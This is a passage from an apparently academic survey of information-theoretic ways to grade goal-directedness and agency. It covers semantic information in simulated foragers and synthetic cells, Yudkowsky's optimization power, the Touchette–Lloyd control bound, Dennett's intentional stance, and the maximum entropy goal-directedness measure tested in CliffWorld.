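They also compare the value with the minimum energy physically needed to acquire the information. The work needed to acquire one bit could instead lower the system's entropy by one bit, so they divide the value by the total information and call the ratio the thermodynamic multiplier. For the simulated agent it is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. With real food it can be enormous. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, knowing where it is yields an extra half a million joules on average. At room temperature, acquiring that bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

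In a second version of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food until it reaches the edge of the world, and stays there. It still eats if the food is in one of the middle three places, which are within reach at the start. If the food is at place 1, the agent goes to place 5 and starves. Scrambling its information helps, because a misinformed agent sometimes moves toward the food. The value of information is therefore negative, about −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it a strength of their theory that information can harm its owner, since philosophers have long held that anything with meaning must be able to mislead.

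The amount of semantic information, however, is again 1.37 bits, because it counts the bits that affect survival in either direction. Grading agency by this amount would make the creature that starves itself as much of an agent as the one that feeds itself. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) describes a similar problem in evolution. Shannon information between environments and types of organism can be large even if every environment contains some of the least fit types. The paper's measure, reproductive information, comes near its maximum only when the fittest types tend to occur in every environment. The value of information would be the natural choice for grading agency, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures is best for identifying agents.

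### Foragers, bacteria and synthetic cells

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves across a square field. The forager travels in a straight line until it senses food within 4 units, then turns towards the food and collects it once it is within 1 unit. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime. To scramble the information, they added random error to the direction of its turn. If the error is spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, each detection supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error.

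Lifetimes hardly changed until the information fell to about 3.6 bits per detection, and then dropped steeply. Geometry explains this threshold. When the food is 4 units away and the forager can reach 1 unit to either side, an aim that is off by up to 14.5 degrees still succeeds. A circle holds about 12.4 of these 29-degree windows, so picking out the right one takes 3.6 bits. The forager's speed affected its lifetime but not the threshold, and three other ways of searching for food gave the same threshold.

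The plateau above the threshold is not perfectly flat, because a slightly wrong aim makes the route slightly longer. Under the strict definition, which allows no loss of viability, all of the unlimited bits from an error-free sensor would therefore be semantic. The 3.6 bits are instead the amount of information needed to keep the forager close to its actual lifetime. As with required information, the figure means little without the corresponding level of success.

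Sowinski and colleagues also derive how long a forager lives if its sensor gives no information about direction. Its lifetime grows with the amount of food it runs into by accident, and above a certain speed, which is lower in a richer field, it lives indefinitely. So a forager with perfect senses has a low value of information if food is so plentiful that it would survive without them.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, criticised this model as too simple because the forager always knows where the nearest food is. They simulated a bacterium that senses only how many nutrients are immediately around it. It moves in a random direction if that number has dropped since the last step or is zero, and otherwise carries straight on. It dies after twenty steps without food, and the source of the nutrients regularly jumps to a new place. They found that the amount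 of information the bacterium can use to survive depends strongly on its environment. According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), which summarises a talk by their co-author Maurizio Magarini, the best survival did not require the most mutual information, and viability was more closely related to transfer entropy. This is another reason to prefer the observed kind of semantic information for systems that act.

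Work on synthetic cells has moved further from the original theory. These are tiny compartments that researchers fill with biochemical machinery to imitate some functions of a living cell. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated one that detects a signal molecule from cancer cells and responds by producing a toxin. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, reports that in this line of work the cell had 2.32 bits about its environment, of which 1.92 were semantic. That is an efficiency of 83%, compared with about 60% for the food-seeking agent. The two percentages measure different things, because viability here meant success at making toxin, which Stano describes as the goal the cell was built for. He adds that the method would be closer to the original if it assessed a synthetic cell's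 existence, but no one has built a synthetic cell that is alive.

Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment*, justify substituting function for survival by treating a cell's functionality "as a proxy of its own existence". Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, go further and define semantic information as what a system needs "to achieve its goal or maintain its existence". Their system is a cancer cell that takes up a drug, and its viability function represents how well the drug delivery works. These studies may well be useful for designing treatments, but they measure the information that serves an engineer's purpose, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert developed their theory to avoid.

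All these results come from simulations. Stano noted in 2023 that experiments on synthetic cells were still missing, and in 2025 Bartlett and colleagues discussed laboratory tests mainly as proposals. One proposal is to place simple self-copying molecules in a flow reactor and vary the light, to see whether traces of past conditions make the molecules more productive.

### Goals other than survival

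Under this measure, every system has the same goal, survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's best defence of this is that an agent has to exist to achieve almost anything else. That is true, but the measure can grade goal-directedness only if the information a system uses for its goals also helps it survive.

A chess program is a clear counterexample. Suppose we scramble the connection between the position on the board and the position the program receives. It will play terribly and lose, but the computer will run just as long as before. Its value of information is therefore zero, the same as a rock's, even though with the connection intact it can reach checkmate from many positions and against many defences. If its owners delete programs that lose, the value becomes positive over a period of months, but the score then reflects the owners' habits and would drop back to zero if they stopped deleting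 them.

One can accept this result and conclude that the goal belongs to the people who use the program. *Cognition spaces* (2026) defines agency similarly, as how much a system's own choices affect its expected viability over time. It describes the artificial component of a human-AI hybrid as an instrument of human agency rather than a viable agent in its own right. This is a reasonable view of whose goal it is, but the program's moves may still be directed at an outcome, which is what goal-directedness ordinarily means.

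Neither the value of information nor the amount of semantic information separates an animal that dies for its young from one that merely starves itself. A parent might attack a much stronger predator whenever one approaches the nest. Its information about the predator shortens its life, because without that information it would attack at the wrong moments, or attack things that are not predators, and live longer on average. Its value of information is therefore negative, like that of the creature that flees its food. The amount of semantic information would be positive for the parent, but it would also be positive for the creature that flees its food.

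A defender of the measure could draw the system's boundary around the whole family, which the attack does help survive, or could add to the list of goals. Bartlett and colleagues count growth and replication as intrinsic goals of organisms alongside viability. They also draw on research into the fitness value of information, which measures how much a cue about the environment can raise a population's growth rate. In the simplest case, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and only offspring of the matching type survive. Without a cue, the best a population can do is produce half of each type and lose half its offspring every year. With a perfect cue it loses none, so 1 bit of information doubles its yearly growth.

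This handles the parent well, and because it depends on present growth rather than ancestry, it avoids one of the two objections to teleosemantics. The other objection still applies, since a goal of replication doesn't apply to a system that does not reproduce. The measure also fails for some systems that do. A person on a hunger strike may follow the news closely and time each statement for the greatest effect, all for a cause that helps neither their survival nor their reproduction. To cover such cases, someone would have to keep adding goals, until the measure was again measuring information for an assigned purpose.

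A high value of observed semantic information is still good evidence that a system's behaviour serves at least one outcome, its own survival. A value near zero is much weaker evidence that the system lacks goals, because it may be pursuing something other than survival. Whether a high value also indicates agency is disputed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) agrees that the most primitive goal of a self-maintaining system is to remain viable, and treats goal-directedness as the tendency to preserve or restore the conditions for this. But it argues that agency in the strong sense also requires a system to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of what has not yet happened. On that view, a bacterium that only reacts to the gradient it is swimming through could have plenty of semantic information and be goal-directed without being an agent.

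## Grading by results, and what results imply about knowledge

A chess program that wins nearly every game scores zero on a scale of survival but would score very high on a scale of results. Grading by results measures how far a system steers the world towards the outcomes it favours, regardless of what it knows. This is attractive because results are usually easier to observe than information. If every extra bit of steering took exactly one extra bit of knowledge, ranking systems by results would give the same order as ranking them by knowledge.

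### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a scale of this kind that also comes in bits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes and asks how small a target the system has hit. Optimization power is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, expressed in bits:

OP = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

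Suppose a hermit crab can end up in one of seven empty shells, which differ in how well they fit, or with no shell, which is worst. The best shell is worth log₂ (8/1) = 3 bits, the second best log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits, the third best 1.42 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and having no shell 0 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good.

Lucky results count in full under this measure. A crab that gets one of the eight outcomes at random averages 1.09 bits, more than a crab that gets the fourth-best shell every time. The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. A crab that always takes the third-best shell scores 1.42 bits. A crab that gambles on even odds of the best shell or no shell averages 1.5 bits, and it would still score higher if the third-best shell fitted almost perfectly and having no shell meant death.

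Repetition reduces the effect of luck. In the two-box world, one meal scores 1 bit whether or not the system smelled the food, but ten meals in a row score 10 bits, which a system that can't smell the food rarely gets. Yudkowsky also suggests grading a plan instead of an outcome, by how small a share of all possible plans have expected utility at least as high. This requires assigning numbers to how good the outcomes are and knowing what each plan would probably lead to.

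The ranking of outcomes needs its own justification. Otherwise, someone could toss a coin thirty times, rank the resulting sequence above all others, and credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should attribute a preference to a system only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than "it lands heads". The rock whose supposed goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock fails for the same reason.

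A high score is evidence that something is steering, but how strong that evidence is depends on what kind of steering one expected. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader imagines knowing in advance that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

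### Compared with what?

The crab's scores depend on treating the eight outcomes as equally likely. Suppose someone also records which of nine crevices a crab without a shell hides in. That makes sixteen outcomes, and the second-best shell now scores 3 bits instead of 2, although the crab has done nothing different. A grade should not change when an observer adds irrelevant detail.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several measures of this kind, replaces the count with a default distribution: the probabilities of the outcomes if the system does nothing, or does some standard thing. Optimization power then becomes

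OP = log₂ (1 / default probability of doing at least this well).

The crevices no longer matter, because together they have the same probability as the single outcome they replace. The default matters a great deal. If a crab that drifted with the tide would have no shell nine times in ten, and otherwise an equal chance of each of the seven shells, the second-best shell is worth 5.1 bits.

The default is easy to find for a thermostat, since one can switch the heating off and watch, but it is harder to find for most systems. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score for getting one can depend mostly on the surroundings. The same reader imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best of all possible worlds and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first shows vastly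 more optimization power. The reader concludes that choosing the right default is practically the whole problem, because that choice already includes a judgement about which tasks are hard.

Another reader objects that optimizers seem to disappear with knowledge, because nothing a system does surprises someone who understands it completely. The reply in that discussion is that surprise is calculated by supposing that no optimizer is present. This answers the objection, but it requires the observer to imagine the system gone and everything else unchanged. With a bird that has spent years moving seeds around a forest, it is not obvious what should count as "everything else".

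Several variants are meant to account for how much better one outcome is than another. One is based on the share of expected utility under the default, measured up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If there are three equally likely outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to the total, so the middle one scores 0 bits however good it is. If we add an outcome that can never happen and make it bad enough, the middle outcome's score rises to about 0.58 bits, which is its score from ranks alone. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the variant because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome.

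John Wentworth's version, which the same survey examines, turns the utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected length of the outcomes' descriptions in a code designed for that distribution. But the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so halving the unit of utility doubles every difference. The survey found no measure that took utilities into account and avoided both problems.

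### What a fall in entropy implies

Whether steering requires information is a separate question, and for one kind of steering it has an exact answer. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure how much more predictable a controller makes the thing it controls. Let S be the state of the world before the system acts, A its action and S′ the state afterwards. The entropy reduction is

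ΔH = H(S) − H(S′),

and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem is the inequality

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S;A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of used information therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum. Ashby's law is the special case in which no fixed response makes the outcome more certain than the disturbance, so that the blind term is at most zero.

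The simplest example is a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. The system can turn it over or leave it. Without looking, the system cannot make the coin more predictable, because turning over a random coin leaves it random. If the system sees the coin, it can turn it over whenever it shows tails, so the coin always ends up heads. This uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, which meets the bound exactly. If the system misreads the coin one time in five, both amounts fall to 0.28 bits.

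The example depends on both actions preserving the difference between heads and tails. If the system could also press the coin into a mould that always leaves it heads up, it could remove the whole bit blindly. The blind term measures how much order the available actions create without knowledge.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider only the rounds in which the system takes a particular action a. In those rounds the starting states have the distribution p(s|a), and the system does the same thing to all of them, just as a blind policy would. The entropy can therefore fall by at most ΔH_blind. Averaged over all actions, this gives

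H(S|A) − H(S′|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

An onlooker who does not know the action is on average no more certain of the final state than one who does, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′|A). It follows that

H(S′) ≥ H(S|A) − ΔH_blind,

and subtracting both sides from H(S) yields the theorem, because H(S) − H(S|A) is the mutual information I(S;A).

The proof also shows why the blind term covers every starting distribution, not just the actual one. A system that sees the world sorts it into cases, and the states within each case can be distributed quite differently from the whole. Suppose a system has to guess the setting of a dial with 32 positions, numbered from 0. A correct guess sets the dial to 0, and a wrong one spins it to a random position other than 0. The dial starts at either 5 or 9, with equal chance. A system that sees the dial always guesses correctly, and removes 1 bit of entropy by using 1 bit of information.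 A blind system guesses wrong half the time and leaves the dial 2.5 bits less predictable than before. If the theorem used −2.5 as its blind term, it would rule out the sighted system's result. The correct blind term is zero, which a blind policy achieves when the dial is certain to start at, say, 5.

Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to a chaotic process, in which small differences grow at every step. Suppose uncertainty about the state grows by at least λ bits per step whatever a blind controller does. Keeping the state within a fixed range then takes at least λ bits of information per step. If the range of possible states doubles at each step, for instance, the controller needs one bit, enough to halve that range, before each correction. This fits the idea that holding a course against disturbance is a mark of goal-directedness, and it sets a minimum on the information needed to do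 so.

The inequality runs in only one direction, since a system may gather information and waste it. Suppose a room's deviations from a thermostat's target temperature and the thermometer's errors both follow bell curves with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects by the full reading replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, which is just as large, so it doesn't reduce entropy. A controller that corrects by half the reading cuts the variance in half, which removes exactly half a bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its advantage over blind control divided by the information it gathers. By that definition, the first controller has an efficiency of 0 and the second an efficiency of 1, though both gather the same half bit.

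A fall in entropy does not identify a goal, and neither does a constant outcome in Ashby's game. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy only as a prerequisite for control.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

The theorem suggests a more general limit, that k bits of observation let a system steer by at most k bits more. Testing this conjecture requires a measure of steering that does not favour a particular outcome. A reasonable choice is to assign the system a random goal, let it act, and count how many bits about the goal an onlooker can read from the result. A system that can bring about any of eight outcomes on demand has 3 bits of control. In information theory, this measure is the capacity of a channel in which the system is the sender, the world is a noisy line and the outcome is the message received.

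The coin on the table fits the conjecture, because 1 bit of observation adds 1 bit of control. A blind system cannot produce heads or tails on demand and has 0 bits of control, while one that sees the coin can produce either and has 1 bit.

Observation can add more bits of control than the number of bits observed. Suppose a system can write a one-million-bit message into a register only if it also enters a random 50-bit password, and a wrong password leaves the register blank. Without seeing the password, the system has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. If it sees the password, it gets the full million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add almost a million bits of control.

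A single bit of observation can nearly double a system's control over the outcome. Suppose a system writes a number with 1,000 binary digits. The number stays as written if its last digit matches a hidden coin toss, and otherwise becomes zero. If the system can't see the coin, it loses half its messages and gets about 500 bits through on average. If it sees the coin, it sets the last digit to match and gets the other 999 bits through every time. With longer numbers, the gain in bits can be as large as one likes.

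These examples don't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, although they appear to. Capacity measures how many different results a system can produce on demand, whereas entropy reduction measures how narrowly it confines the results of one policy. The more important difference is in the baseline. In a variant of the password example, the register starts with a million random bits and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. A system that knows the password sets the register to one particular string every time, removing a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. A blind system facing the same random password removes about a billionth of a bit.

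But the theorem's blind term allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the string that the blind system happens to enter. From that start, a blind policy also removes a million bits. The inequality becomes

1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50,

which is true and says nothing about whether the system knew the password. All the leverage of the lock has gone into the blind term.

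The old contents of the register cannot vanish in a physical world. Touchette and Lloyd note that when a controller acts blindly, any entropy it removes from a system must reappear in the controller or the environment. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the safe position might release a single photon of waste heat, whose state doesn't matter to anyone. Both measures of steering therefore apply to a chosen part of the world, where a few bits of knowledge can have a very large effect.

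Setting a register to one string out of 2^1,000,000 counts as a million bits of optimization power, but the task requires only 50 bits of information. The two measures can thus differ by a factor of 20,000 on a single act. A larger register would widen the gap without requiring the system to learn more.

### Aiming at a particular outcome

Connecting results more closely with information requires bringing the goal back in. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) mentions a 2013 suggestion by Delvenne and Sandberg for extending the Touchette–Lloyd bound to more general costs. Simply replacing entropy with expected reward does not work if the blind term still covers every starting distribution. Some combination of starting state and action gives the highest possible reward. If the world always starts in that state, a blind policy that always takes that action does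 as well as any system can, so the bound is always true but never informative.

A better comparison holds the starting distribution fixed and asks how surprising success would be for a blind policy. Let b(s) be the probability that the policy succeeds in state s, so that log₂ 1/b(s) is the surprise in bits. A system that always succeeds must then satisfy

I(S;A) ≥ the average of log₂ 1/b(s),

for whichever blind policy makes that average smallest.

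To see why, we can scramble the connection between the system's actions and the state, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do with a system's knowledge. I(S;A) is then the average divergence between the real system's actions and the scrambled system's. Since outcomes follow from actions, the divergence between the two systems' outcomes can't be larger than the divergence between their actions. In state s the real system succeeds for certain and the scrambled one succeeds with probability b(s), so their outcomes diverge by log₂ 1/b(s). The scrambled system is one of the blind policies, so the best blind policy's average surprise is no larger than the scrambled system's.

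The same reasoning covers goals that are distributions. A bird that hides its seeds from thieves may do best to spread them evenly over many sites, but this result has high entropy, so entropy reduction would count it as a failure. We can instead measure the bird's success by the divergence D(g‖p) between its target distribution g and the distribution p it achieves. If the bird matches g exactly in every state of the forest, it must use at least as many bits of information as the smallest average divergence that a blind policy leaves.

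Even when results are graded only as success or failure, the new bound can be informative where the old one is not. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. Staying at home counts as failure. Someone who succeeds on 99% of both wet and dry days turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into 0.08 bits of uncertainty about success, a reduction of 0.92 bits. But someone who stays at home every day always fails, which removes the whole bit without using any information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd inequality is then 0.92 ≤ 1 + I(S;A), which holds even if I(S;A) is zero, as it would be if the successful person never looked outside.

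With the goal in place, staying at home no longer helps. A blind policy does best by taking the umbrella on a random half of days, so success has 1 bit of surprise in either weather. This is the two-box task with a useless third action, so perfect success requires at least 1 bit of information, and success on 99% of days requires at least 0.92 bits.

The figure of 0.92 shows why the bound needs a correction when success is less than certain. It would be natural to take the surprise of success under the blind policy, 1 bit, and subtract the surprise that remains under the actual policy, log₂ (1/0.99) or about 0.01 bits. The result is 0.99 bits, which is too high, because a person can reach 99% with only 0.92. The subtraction treats every day as a success. On the remaining 1% of days, the person's choice points to the wrong weather, and those days reduce the information that the choices carry.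 For a success rate q in this example, the correction is

(1 − q) log₂ [q/(1 − q)].

The correction is 0.07 bits at 99% success and 0.32 bits at 90%, where it lowers the figure from 0.85 bits to the true minimum of 0.53. It shrinks to zero as success approaches certainty. For less reliable systems it can be large relative to the minimum, so a high success rate can be converted into information without a sizeable correction only when it is close to 100%.

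A repair service gives a less symmetrical case. Suppose a machine can have six faults, all equally likely, and a technician has five possible repairs. Restarting the machine cures two of the faults, and each of the other repairs cures one of the remaining four. The technician always picks a repair that works. The best blind policy for this bound restarts the machine a third of the time and makes each of the other repairs a sixth of the time. Success then has a surprise of log₂ 3 for the two faults that a restart cures and log₂ 6 for the others, so the technician must use at least

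(1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ 6 ≈ 2.25 bits.

Calculating this took only the odds of the faults and a list of what each repair cures. Nobody had to watch the technician decide.

The entropy theorem guarantees much less information. If we record only whether the machine ends up working, the technician reduces an uncertainty of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits to zero. For the blind term, we may choose the most favourable start, which is one where the repair always fails. If we apply a repair that cures a single fault only to machines that have one of the other five, the result is perfectly predictable, and the entropy falls by log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees only about 0.26 bits of information, because it treats reliable failure as equal to reliable repair.

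When each action has a definite result, the lower bound can be attained, so the information required for certain success equals the bound. Required information is therefore a measure of results, like optimization power, but its baseline is the best blind policy, and it averages the surprise of success over the states of the world. In the password example, the best blind policy writes the desired message and guesses the password, so success has a surprise of 50 bits. Optimization power reaches a million bits because in its baseline the contents of the register are random too.

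The averaging matters in less even tasks. Restarting every machine gives the highest blind success rate, repairing a third of them. If the technician's manager compares the results with that rate, a repair is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of optimization power. The technician still needs 2.25 bits, because restarting never fixes four of the faults.

A success rate above that of every blind policy, under the same conditions, therefore proves that a system's actions depend on the state of the world. The proof requires enough rounds to rule out luck and a correct list of what blind policies could have done. It sets a minimum on the information used but no maximum, since a technician could also choose between two equally good screwdrivers according to the weather. The minimum covers only information about what varies from round to round. Knowing which repair fixes which fault adds nothing to I(S;A),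 because that fact about the machine is the same every day. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) count this fixed knowledge in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* and arrive at n log m bits for an optimal deterministic policy in a world of n states and m actions.

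## Grading by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Yudkowsky would attribute a preference to a system only if stating that preference shortens the description of what happens next. If we grade systems by this rule alone, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps an observer predict its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.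 The intentional stance works well for people and fairly well for fish, clams and chess computers. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs and desires.

Knowing that a chess player wants to win rules out most legal moves, though it rarely identifies a single one. If thirty moves are legal and only six make sense given that goal, knowing the goal removes log₂(30/6) ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the player's move.

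However, a goal has to predict a system's behaviour better than some other method does, not just accurately. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew it would. The grade depends on which other method the goal is compared with.

This raises the worry that the grade describes the observer rather than the system. Dennett discusses Martians who can predict every human movement from particle physics, without using goals. He replies that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could place the same order with countless different finger movements, and the market would respond in the same way to all of them. He argues that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Measuring how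 well it works still requires specifying another way of predicting behaviour to compare it with.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a mechanical description as the alternative. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and M_g the same average over many possible agents. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

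P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism. A purely reactive system can count as an agent. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

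Orseau and colleagues test the method on a triangle that moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The table gives the surprise, −ln M, of each path under both hypotheses, so lower numbers mean better predictions. Surprise is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

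| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The fifth result depends on an agent hypothesis that lets the goal change. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis has a figure of 92.1, and the device hypothesis scores better. The method gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, although neither hypothesis predicts the path well. Treating all four moves as equally likely would give a surprise of 138.6 nats, lower than either hypothesis gives.

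The probability also does not measure how goal-directed a system is. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to one, and the roundabout path to the blue balloon by almost 100,000 to one. The roundabout path is less efficient, but it provides more evidence because it is longer. If an observer watches long enough, a clumsy agent and a skilful one will both have a probability close to 1.

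The choice of possible devices also matters. Suppose they include every computer program, with shorter programs more likely. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time too. But agents would still not be penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving complex goals a lower prior probability.

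### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use a simpler alternative, a system that chooses every action with equal probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

To predict behaviour from a goal, one also needs to know how competent the system is. Assuming perfect competence would make a single mistake infinitely surprising. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy can attain, and for each one they take the policy with the highest entropy. This policy is as random as it can be while still doing that well, so it assumes nothing else about the system. For a single decision, the policies in this family have the form

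π_β(a|s) = 2^(βU(s,a)) / Σ 2^(βU(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the formula for computing required information without the factor p(a) that allowed for habits. Here β can also be negative, which makes the system worse than random.

The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log₂ π_β(a|s) − log₂ (1/n)) ],

where n is the number of available actions and the sum covers all the system's decisions.

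In their main example, a mouse smells whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Every policy in the family moves towards the cheese with some fixed probability q, so the average logarithm of the prediction is

0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂ (1 − q).

This is highest at q = 0.8, which corresponds to β = 1, and equals −0.72 bits there. A random guess gives −1 bit, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. Overestimating the mouse by predicting 95% success would improve on the random guess by only 0.08 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues report the two scores in nats, as 0.19 and 0.69.) In this symmetrical case, the scores equal the used information.

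When there are many decisions, a soft version of value iteration replaces U with

Q(s,a) = E[ r + (1/β) log₂ Σ 2^(βQ(s′,a′)) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the next actions a′. The logarithm acts as a softened maximum, because it assumes that the system will go on choosing imperfectly. To find the best β, one raises it as long as the real system earns more than the predicted one, and lowers it in the opposite case. The fit is best when both earn the same.

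So two systems with the same expected utility get the same score in a given environment and for a given goal. For example, a mouse that always finds cheese on the left but only 60% of the time on the right also succeeds 80% of the time, and also scores 0.28 bits. When the goal is known, MEG grades systems by their results, although it measures those results by how well they rule out random action.

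### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the units of the utility function do not affect their measure. If we double every reward, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. An observer who fixed β at 1 would predict that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time under the original rewards and 94% under the doubled ones. A mouse that always gets the cheese would then seem more goal-directed only because the units changed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that methods for inferring goals from behaviour can have this problem.

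The score is never negative, because the family always includes the random policy. Its maximum is the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if exactly one policy is optimal and the system follows it. Ten choices between four moves allow up to 20 bits, while the mouse's single choice allows at most one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system pursues the goal rather than acting at random, so a larger problem can provide more evidence.

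The score is zero if the system cannot affect the goal. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the highest-entropy policy is the random one, which predicts behaviour no better than the baseline.

Suppose a bird's actions in autumn affect its winter food supply only through the seeds it has hidden by the first snow. For any goal about the winter food supply, there is then a goal about the hidden seeds on which every policy does equally well. This goal values each arrangement of seeds by the food it is likely to provide. Across all possible goals of each kind, the bird must therefore score at least as high for the seeds as for the winter food supply. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the final outcome occurs.

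### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables, score every utility function of those variables, and take the highest score. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three kinds of goal need checking: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

The score depends on which variables the observer chooses as targets. If the targets include the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how directed a language model is at its own text. If the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal is about, the score can be misleadingly low.

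For complicated environments, they represent the possible goals with a neural network and search for the best one by gradient ascent. The search may not find the best goal, so the result is only a lower bound. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They test whether a policy is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations.

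### Cliffs and wider targets

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid of squares. An agent starts in the top left corner, and its goal is the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, each cliff square gives −10 and every other square gives −1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it.

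The first experiment mixed random actions into an optimal policy. With random actions 10% of the time, the score for the true reward was 2.4 nats, compared with 37.8 for an optimal policy in the other experiment. It fell to 0.95 at 30% and 0.20 at 50%. The most predictive goal found by search scored 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9 at the same levels. That goal was therefore very different from the reward the policy was designed for. The likely reason is that even rare random moves near a cliff greatly reduce the agent's reward, and the score for the true reward depends only on how much reward the agent gets.

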